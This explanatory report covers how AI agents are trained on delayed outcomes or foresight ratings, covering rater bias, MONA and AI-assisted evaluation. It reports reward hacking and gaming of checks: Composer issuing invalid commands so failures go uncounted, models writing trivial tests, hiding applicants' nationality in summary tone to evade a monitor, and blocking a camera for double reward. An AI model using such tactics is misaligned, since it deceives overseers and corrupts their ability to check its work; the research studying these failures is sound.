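Some developers use real outcomes instead, if these arrive soon enough. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its agent Composer on its users' reactions. The company releases a version, turns what users do into rewards, adjusts the model, runs its standard tests and releases the next version. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of real interactions.

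In a randomised comparison, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest and took a lot of data. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. They also try to train each version on users' reactions to that version, because data from earlier versions would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

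Long delays would make such matching difficult. Most of Composer's interactions are short, so feedback arrives within an hour. If the company had to wait 30 days for an outcome, it could release up to 144 newer versions in the meantime. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer between checks, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since users would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

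Even with real users, Cursor's agent, Composer, exploited gaps in its rewards by avoiding outcomes that would be measured. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, so that the failures would not count against it. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

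An edit may also survive because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. The time zone setting in the retailer's new database would survive until the end of the month, and a training system that checked after an hour or a week would count it as a success.

Whether users keep suggested code is still more informative than whether they accept it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first built its code-completion tool, Copilot, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it added a measure of how many characters users accept and don't soon delete. A later model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Length also caused trouble in training, where an early version learned to pad its suggestions with unnecessary comments.

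Developers can also use a delayed signal to check training instead of using it as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers trained successive versions with reward models and then compared how much people used them over a week. The reward model rated the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. But use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Heavier use doesn't prove that a chatbot is good for people, but the week-long test revealed a problem that the reward model's scores had not shown.

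Advertisers have dealt with late outcomes for longer. A person may click on an advert on Monday and buy the product on Thursday, so a system trained on Tuesday's data will treat the click as a failure. *DMRL* (2026), a study of advertising recommendations, describes two groups of remedies. One corrects the early labels to account for purchases that haven't happened yet, and the other predicts long-term results from early signals. The second again replaces the outcome with a forecast, but this forecast comes from a statistical model fitted to past results, so developers can check how often it has been right.

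### Training on events that have happened

Forecasting is one of the few tasks in which the world eventually supplies a clear verdict. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small language model on yes-or-no questions, starting with 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket. The model gave a probability p and received the reward

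−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average penalty on new questions fell from 0.215 to 0.190 after training on a larger set and combining seven forecasts per question. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, OpenAI's much larger o1 model scored 0.202, and the market's own prices scored 0.151.

Outcomes like these are noisy, because a good forecast can look bad when something unlikely happens. For example, if an event has a 10% chance and the model tries forecasts of 0% and 10%, the 0% forecast scores better by 0.01 the nine times in ten that the event doesn't happen, and the 10% forecast scores better by 0.19 the one time in ten that it does. On average, the 10% forecast scores better because it matches the true chance.

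But a common training algorithm rescales the scores within each question, so that small and large differences count equally. The 0% forecast then scores better nine times as often as it scores worse, and training pushes the model towards certainty. In a version trained this way without safeguards, 39% of forecasts lay in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the rescaling reduced this to 8%, though the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched language mid-answer. The same rescaling could harm an agent whose shortcuts usually save a little time but occasionally destroy a database.

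Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by using questions whose answers were already known. This works for forecasting because the model's prediction doesn't affect the event, so researchers can score a new forecast against an old outcome. But the retailer's invoices depend on what the agent did, so researchers can't use the outcome of last month's migration to score a different migration proposed today.

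In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited only a day for the outcomes. Each evening their system gave a model 500 questions about the next day and stored its searches and predictions. The following evening it looked up the answers, added the rewards to the stored records and updated the model. Over eight days, accuracy generally improved for three small models, and their stated probabilities moved closer to the actual frequencies. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports similar gains from training on real events after they had resolved.

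Even with a one-day delay, an average of 36% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time, because a source had not yet published the result or the event had been postponed. The system discarded these questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful data and leave longer delays to future work. Discarding late outcomes could also bias the training if they differ from outcomes that arrive on time. Similarly, a developer who waited a week for complaints about an agent's migrations would miss any problems that arose in the fourth week.

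### When thanks counts as success

Most tasks don't produce a surviving edit or a resolved question, so a system may have to infer the outcome from the user's reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated how this can go wrong. A small language model shopped for simulated customers in a mock online store, attempting 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted, and it regularly took an exam on the same 50 tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

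In five of the runs, the judge was a second small model that read the customer's request and reaction but never saw the result. The customers reacted much as people do, in that some praised or complained, some moved on without comment, and others gave up politely. One customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, but the agent bought nothing. The customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, and the failed attempt became a training example.

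On the first night, three of the five runs trained on one to three such attempts, in which the agent politely gave up. Their exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because the agent had largely stopped buying anything. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks, close to the average of 62 for runs that trained on the true outcome. Early mistakes were so damaging partly because the judge accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could make up much of that night's training.

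Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 16% for the earlier judge. Four of five runs with the new judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

The improvement didn't last. By day 60, the four successful runs had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. The strict judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more in the runs with true outcomes. This shortage may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this. The strict judge's instructions also contained an example almost identical to the loafers reaction, so its improvement on these customers may overstate how well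 it would read other customers.

Reading the customer's reaction more accurately can't help if the customer doesn't know the outcome. In a second set of simulations, the agent handled customer service for airlines and shops, and the customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly at the end, although the agent had not completed the task. The judge correctly understood that the customer was satisfied. Of all the conversations the judge accepted in these simulations, 80% were failures.

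Over 30 days of training on those conversations, the share of exam tasks that the larger of two small models completed fell from 23% to 4%. The completion rate also fell in runs trained on true outcomes, to 13%, so false successes don't explain the whole decline. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the model ended at 35% when trained on true outcomes and 2% when trained on customers' reactions.

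Kongsilp proposes learning from what customers do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because politeness is less likely to affect what people do than what they say. Nobody has yet tested this over long periods, and the signal would arrive only after the customer had discovered the problem.

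## When does knowing the outcome mislead the rater?

Knowing the outcome gives a rater more information, but it can also mislead them in two ways. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so a rater may mark down a sensible decision that turned out badly or praise a reckless one that succeeded. Some actions also change the people they affect, so a rater who was affected may approve of something they would have rejected beforehand.

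### The same operation, a different result

Outcome bias occurs when people judge a decision by its result even though they already know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

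Each student judged both versions, placed far apart in the list, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, students rated decisions with good results 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions with bad results. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven showed the bias too.

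Students might still have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. A later experiment with 40 students made that kind of suspicion less plausible by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 when they learned the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned it would have won.

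Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The outcome affected ratings much more than in 1988, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about a failure 71% to 78% of the time. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

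Like Aiyer and colleagues' participants, most raters of agents see one result and not its alternative. But the bias may not affect every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance results affect how ethical a decision seems, and its main analysis did not confirm the original finding.

### Seeing it coming afterwards

Participants in those experiments saw the odds. A migration log doesn't include the odds of failure, so a rater has to estimate them, and knowing the result can distort the estimate. This distortion is called hindsight bias, which *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes as a failure to realise how much observing an event has changed one's view of the world.

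In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. He told some students no ending. He told the others that one of the four had happened, but for most of them this was false. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

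The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly mattered. An operations manager who knows about the wrong invoices may similarly see the time zone line in the log as an obvious warning and mark the agent down for missing it, even though she missed it herself.

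Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have if they had not known it, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

Later evidence is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One succeeded, with 890 people and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two failed, including a preregistered study, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025). *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older meta-analysis of 122 studies, found an overall correlation of 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's estimates. The size of the effect varied with people's familiarity with the task.

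Hindsight bias also takes several forms, which don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable after learning the result, the reverse of the usual finding, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened. Some people can also undo the effect when asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it a probability of 59%, but 49% when asked to judge as if they didn't know it. Outcome bias therefore looks like the more consistent problem for raters, while the size of hindsight bias seems to depend on the task.

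### When the outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey say a judge should use the outcome when the decision-maker knew more than the judge, because the outcome is then evidence about the quality of the decision. This is often the case outside the laboratory, but in their experiments they told the students everything the decision-maker knew. They add that using the outcome matters most when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them.

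Suppose half of all migrations are careless, and that careless ones fail 40% of the time and careful ones 5%. If the manager can't tell from the log which kind she has, a failure should raise her estimate of the chance that the agent was careless from 50% to 89%, and a success should lower it to 39%. If the log shows whether the agent checked its work, she learns nothing more about its care from the outcome, and she would be rewarding luck if she counted it in her rating.

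This is a good reply to the objection from luck when a single rater has a poor view of the run, but it doesn't help once a developer combines thousands of such ratings.

### A plan that wins nine times in ten

An agent can choose between two plans. The safe plan always yields 3 points. The risky plan yields 4 points nine times in ten and loses 50 otherwise, so on average it is worth

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4

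Suppose the raters are unbiased, see how each run turned out, and choose by the logistic formula. When the risky plan succeeds, it leads by one point and they choose it 73% of the time. When it fails, it trails by 53 points and they almost never choose it. Overall, they choose the risky plan in 0.9 × 73%, or about 66%, of comparisons.

A reward model that is given only the plans has to fit that 66% with one score per plan. The best fit scores the risky plan about 0.65 points above the safe one, although the risky plan is actually 4.4 points worse. More ratings don't help, because the raters' answers are accurate and the reward model already fits them perfectly. Raters who knew the odds and judged the plans before the outcome would choose the risky one about once in 80 comparisons.

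The remedy is to give the reward model the outcomes as well. It can then score a win slightly above the safe result and a loss far below it. During training, the reinforcement learning algorithm tries the risky plan many times and receives each score as often as that outcome occurs, so the plan gets a low average score without any rater having to work out the average.

This works only if the reward model learns roughly how bad a loss is. If a loss were worth −5 instead of −50, the risky plan would average 3.1 and be the better choice. But raters comparing a loss of 5 with a gain of 3 would prefer the loss only about once in 3,000 comparisons, so their answers would look almost the same as with a loss of 50. To teach the model the difference, the developer has to collect comparisons between bad outcomes, such as an hour's outage and a destroyed database.

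Methods that train the agent directly on comparisons, without a reward model, offer no obvious way to include the outcome. One of the two methods in *RLHS* has this limitation, but it probably did little harm there because whether a television had 8K depended little on luck.

### Hidden context

The risky plan is an example of a more general problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects ratings but that the reward model never receives. It might be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or, as here, the result of the run.

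Given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, standard preference learning provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that raters prefer it to another option. With two plans, the one that wins more comparisons ranks first. The ranking depends on how often an option wins, not by how much, so a loss of 50 points lowers a risky plan's ranking hardly more than a loss of 5.

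The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain 10. Including it gains 1.2 points per user on average, but the answer that includes it loses four comparisons in five, so training removes the information.

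If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation independently to each option, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Two migration plans with much the same small hazards should therefore be ranked correctly. The ranking can be wrong when only one plan carries a hidden risk of rare disaster. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, as the losses of 5 and 50 illustrate.

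A developer can look for signs of hidden context with distributional preference learning, which has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number. One test used a public set of chatbot ratings in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model was not told which raters had judged which. With one version of the method, differences between the replies explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores on either half of the data alone, but only 53% on the combined data, a sign that something else was affecting the ratings.

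The researchers then scored each reply at the 1% mark of its predicted range, near the bottom. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful reply. An ordinary reward model preferred it 25% of the time, and the model that predicts a range, scored this cautiously, did so 13% of the time. The cautious scoring was slightly less accurate on helpfulness (66% against 68%). A developer could score agents' plans the same way. But a model that never learns how large the losses are can only flag the risky plan as uncertain, and would also mark down a harmless plan with variable results.

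### Asking the people whom the action has changed

Luck is a statistical problem that more data of the right kind can reduce. The other objection is that the action may have altered the rater. Uesato makes this argument in the online post *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, which discusses "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, such as whether somebody has tampered with a camera.

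An advert could leave everyone who sees it obsessed with paperclips. People who consider in advance whether to show it would foresee the obsession and refuse, but if the developer asks them afterwards, they will be happy with their paperclips and rate the advert highly. An AI that honestly reported everything it knew would not solve this problem, because the high ratings don't come from lies or faulty sensors. Training on such ratings would reward whatever makes people say that things went well, including manipulation.

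The Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study who approved of conversations that seemed to have misled them may be a milder case.

The proposed defence is decoupled feedback, in which people rate an action that has not affected them. The simplest way is to ask for ratings before the agent acts. A developer could also ask afterwards, using raters who experienced a different action. Either way, changing people's minds can't raise an action's rating.

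A simulated outcome can be decoupled too, if the rater judges the facts directly, such as the television's lack of 8K. A rater who learns only that the simulated customer was thrilled is relying on the judgement of a customer the chatbot may have misled.

### Hindsight creep

Uesato calls this slippage "hindsight creep" and describes two ways it can happen. One is that the rater can't make sense of the future being rated. Anyone can see that something has gone wrong in the paperclip case, but a future with unfamiliar technologies and customs is harder to assess. The rater may be tempted to ask whether the people in it seem content, which brings the manipulated verdict back in even though the rating takes place in advance.

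The evidence can also mislead the rater. Suppose the rater reads a forecast of what people will write about the result, but no forecast of the result itself. If the agent's actions would lead those people to write glowing reports, the rater sees only praise, whether or not the result is good. A manager who rates a proposed migration by its predicted customer satisfaction score has the same problem.

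An ELK report co-author replied in the comments. He accepted that deferring to future people reintroduces the problem, but doubted that judging in advance has to be very hard. People do it whenever they decide what to do tomorrow and trust their future selves to decide about the day after. In his view, people in 2026 can judge whether 2027 looks good, people in 2027 can judge 2028, and so on, so nobody in 2026 needs to judge the world of 2030.

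He also suggested that raters could list the influences they want, such as conversations with friends, and let the AI expose them only to those, so that they wouldn't need to detect subtle manipulation. He conceded that the list might be hard to write, because people's views develop through social competition that AI advisers could distort. He called the whole process "definitely a bit scary" but not really worse than how people already plan their lives.

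Neither side offers data, but the reply is persuasive for decisions whose effects unfold slowly enough for the people living in each year to notice a mistake. It is weaker if small changes add up, because each step could look acceptable to people whom the previous step had slightly changed.

### Approving each step in advance

Training can apply the same idea on a much smaller scale, one action at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, combine a short-sighted training algorithm with a far-sighted rater (MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises

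reward now + all the reward expected later

while MONA picks the action that maximises

reward now + the rater's approval

The approval is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Like TAMER, the method sets the discount factor to zero, but it does so to stop the agent from learning plans in which an early step prepares a later deception.

Farquhar and colleagues call such plans multi-step reward hacking. In the retailer's migration, for example, the agent's script discards error messages early on, and the clean log later earns a high rating. Under ordinary training, that rating reinforces the earlier decision to discard the messages, which it can't do under MONA. The agent would then discard them only if a rater, asked at that moment, thought it a good idea, and few would. A rater could object simply because the step has no apparent use,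 without suspecting deception.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks. In the two tasks that used language models, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether reward from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it collected less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the worse model.

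The loan task was about hidden messages. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 left over each year as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with identical figures as having an "extremely low margin". Switching the nationalities made its accuracy collapse. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality,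 and the switch did not affect its accuracy.

The last task was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both into the hole for double reward, but the MONA agent didn't do this. In this task, the researchers could also make the approval less accurate. With very noisy approval, a fully short-sighted agent often failed the task, but letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance and was still too short a horizon to produce the camera trick.

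These tasks are simple, and the researchers designed each one to reward a particular trick. The tasks show that the mechanism works as described, but not how often it would matter in a real migration.

### When approval peeks at the result

MONA depends on the rater not looking at what the action led to. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater's forecast with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The hidden messages came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decision.

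This is a measurable form of hindsight creep. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce the approval, from safest to least safe.

| How the rater decides whether to approve a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | The agent can't use plans that the rater couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent carries on | The rater may still misjudge a single step |
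| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that a trick produces it |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation and looks at the score | The step may steer the rater into completing the trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Nearly the same as ordinary training, apart from tricks that the simulation can't reproduce |
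| Lets the agent finish for real | Identical to ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. *RLHS*-style hindsight simulation sits near the bottom of the table. They note that it targets sycophancy, a one-step problem that their own method can't fix. For future systems that far exceed human abilities, they think it safer to keep foresight ratings and address one-step problems in other ways, such as giving raters AI assistance.

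### What foresight costs

An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose value its raters can see. Leike and colleagues gave AlphaGo's move as a reason to judge outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent would probably never find one like it. A strategy that no expert understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and Farquhar and colleagues would rather miss the brilliant strategies than risk the exploits.

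How much performance MONA gives up depends on the raters. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behaviour if the raters' approval of each step equals its true value, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. If the approval instead reflects how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025 they judged the loss too great for the systems then available and recommended better monitoring instead, except where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

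Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is, so a false claim in the closing report would still be rewarded. In the programming task, a model could write code that checked for the known test cases and returned the expected answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for a rater to judge accurately.

Rating an agent's work before the outcome is known can also teach the agent to sound far-sighted. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* imagines a model trained on real results only when its forecasts resolved within about a month. A reward model scored longer-range forecasts as soon as they were made. When asked for a three-month forecast, the model gives reasoning that would score well with the reward model, even though it could have made a better prediction. The scenario is hypothetical, but it describes the same incentive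 that Wen and colleagues found in models trained to win raters' approval.

### Which to use for which decision

Hindsight is safer when the rater couldn't have foreseen the consequence and the agent can't influence how that consequence is measured. For example, a manager asked in advance would have approved the time zone setting, so MONA would have reinforced the mistake. A test run of the billing program would have exposed it, however persuasive the agent was. Luck matters little here because the setting goes wrong every time.

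Foresight is safer when the outcome includes a change in the rater's own beliefs or wishes, as with personal advice, or when the agent can interfere with the measurement. It is also better when the danger is rare and severe, provided somebody knows the odds. A developer who watches ten runs of the risky plan has a 35% chance of never seeing it fail, and on a live database even one failure may be unacceptable. But the rater has to understand the step, because otherwise their approval is a guess.

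Developers can also combine the two. Uesato describes a scheme from the ELK report in which a model learns from real events to predict an action's results, and people judge those predicted results before anyone acts. The retailer could train such a model on past migrations. Before the next one, the model might predict that the new time zone will put some orders on the wrong invoice, and the manager could refuse the migration. The model has to predict the effect on the invoices, though. If it predicts how satisfied she will be at the end of the month, an agent that hides the errors from her will still get a better rating than one that reports them.

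## Can raters be taught or helped to judge better?

The retailer could keep its training algorithm but change the operations manager's job. It could teach her how to rate, reword the question she answers, divide the log among several people, or give her an AI assistant that has read all 30,000 lines. Researchers have tested versions of each. These changes help mostly with information that a rater could have read but didn't. They help much less with a failure that left no trace or an invoice that doesn't exist yet.

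### Showing, teaching and asking

Researchers usually look for the rule, such as partial return or regret, that best describes how people choose between clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, picked the rule first and tried to get people to follow it. They used the delivery-van game from Knox's earlier studies, taught everyone the prices on the map, and tried three changes:

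- They displayed each clip's partial return to one group and its regret to another, without telling anyone to use the numbers.
- They taught one group to choose the clip with the higher "score so far", and another to choose the one with the "biggest possible final score", meaning the money earned plus the most the van could still earn. (Both clips in a pair began in the same place, so the second rule ranks them as regret does.) People practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on the last 12.
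- They replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another.

The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, compared with a control group.

| Change to the task | People per group | Match with partial return, control and changed | Match with regret, control and changed |
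|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49%, then 75% | 56%, then 76% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 54%, then 76% | 69%, then 75% |
| Teach it in one game, rate another | 10 | 60%, then 86% | 73%, then 73% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 55%, then 65% | 70%, then 69% |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true rewards, which nobody does for a real task, so that experiment only tested whether people could be steered at all. Teaching and rewording could work in practice, because a developer can teach the rule in a practice game and then ask for ratings of something else. In the third row, people learned the rule in the van game and then rated a spaceship game with different prices. The training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The regret group found it harder to concentrate and thought themselves worse at the calculation, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect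 they were tired. That group also had less room to improve. In all four control groups, choices matched regret more often than partial return, which is further evidence that people consider what would happen after a clip ends.

Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only the shift towards partial return was significant. In a version of the game with tunnels that dropped the van at a random place, the researchers asked one group the same question about decision-making and another group a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly moved people towards its intended rule. The new one was meant to make people consider where the van ended up but significantly moved them towards regret instead, which suggests that the effect of wording is hard to predict.

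The experiments were small. Each set of roughly 500 choices came from about ten people, and the significance tests treat every choice as separate evidence. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The people who learned a rule also answered a question that named it, so some of the apparent effect of teaching may come from the question's wording.

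### Does following the rule make a rater right?

A rater can answer the way the algorithm assumes without judging well. When the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those taught regret averaged 6.3 on a seven-point scale and those taught partial return averaged 4.2, so the second group was giving answers it only partly agreed with.

Defenders of the training argue that it changes how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. In the earlier example, clip A earns nothing but stops one step from a goal worth 10, while clip B earns 2 and ends where nothing more is possible. A rater trained in partial return picks B, which is bad advice about driving. But an algorithm that assumes partial return infers only that B earned more than A within the clips, which is true. It can learn the value of the goal from other clips and plan the route itself.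 If the rater picks A, as most people would, the same algorithm wrongly concludes that the steps in A earned more than 2.

This only works if the other clips exist. In the first teaching experiment, only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip in which the game ended before the usual three moves. Agents trained on the partial-return group's ratings often did badly, even though the ratings fitted the rule well. The agents did better after the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination.

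It also works only if raters know what they are looking at, as the van raters did. Teaching a rule or rewording a question doesn't supply any of the three kinds of missing information. The manager still can't see the failed component, hasn't read the middle of the log, and doesn't know what the time zone setting will do. Asking about "immediate outcomes" could even lose information, because the database specialist would have to leave out her forecast about the invoices.

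Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting ratings under both the partial return and regret rules. An algorithm can learn from partial return ratings that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret ratings that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Splitting a long record

Rating a whole novel, which Leike and colleagues gave as an example of a long task, takes a lot of reading. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) tried a way to avoid this. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one text covered the whole book. A rater could judge any step by comparing a summary with the few pages or shorter summaries it condensed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an early success on a realistic task.

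Splitting a long record into parts helps raters read all of it, but it doesn't show them anything the record leaves out. It also relies on the assumption that the whole is sound if each part is.

That assumption fails when the error is in how the parts fit together. One rater could confirm that the migration correctly writes times in the new time zone, and another that the billing program correctly reads times in the old one. Both would approve, and the invoices would still be wrong, because nobody was asked whether the two settings match. Summaries of summaries have a similar weakness. If the first summary omits the warning about truncated addresses, a rater who compares the second summary with the first will find the second faithful.

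Xu and colleagues found that splitting a problem into subtasks can leave out the question people were meant to answer. They had GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, divide each problem into about nine subtasks, answer those it had high confidence in and pass the rest to people. It then combined the answers. Compared with people who tackled the whole problem unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, did not change on any of three sets of deception problems, and fell by 42 points on a set of very hard science questions. Some of the deception problems asked whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model split one kind of conversation into subtasks about its surface content, such as gardening advice, so nobody considered the AI's behaviour.

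These figures come from 122 problems across eight sources, or about 15 each. The gain on long texts is only weak evidence that people judge short parts better than long wholes, because the model passed just 0.5% of those subtasks to people, although they could override its answers to the rest.

A record can be split by question instead of by length. Rosset and colleagues built an automated checker that gathers the most relevant screenshots for each criterion from anywhere in the run, which lets it connect steps that are far apart. A person could work from the same sets of screenshots. But someone has to write the criteria, and language models often added requirements the user had never stated. When a model wrote and scored the criteria in one step, it tailored them to what the agent had done, so the researchers had it write them before it saw the run. They also had to keep the criteria independent,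 because otherwise the agent lost points several times for one early mistake.

### Evidence or a verdict?

An AI assistant can also read the record and tell the rater what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues describe the result as mixed, because CriticGPT outperformed individual people but people working with it did no better than it did alone. There was also a trade-off between finding more real problems and inventing false ones.

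Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of an AI's help are useful. Their raters checked whether sentences written by AI were accurate, which is a much smaller job than judging an agent's run. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Each group of about 70 people saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged 60% of these correctly, and people without help judged 69% correctly.

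Search results with quoted evidence raised people's accuracy to 73%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79%, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Also showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out overall. Showing people two opposing arguments had no detectable effect.

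Raters in Rosset and colleagues' experiment changed their verdicts after seeing the checker's reasoning and verdict together. When the checker's output was wrong, that combination misled Jain's raters the most.

Xu and colleagues found much the same thing when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on problems where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own accuracy. It rose by 17 points where the AI had the right answer and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, where it didn't. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

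Practice may improve accuracy more than either kind of help. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, though some of that rise could be due to weaker raters dropping out. Quoted evidence no longer made a detectable difference for these more experienced raters, and seeing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate (p = 0.004). A developer who tests an aid on new raters can't assume it will still help them after a few months.

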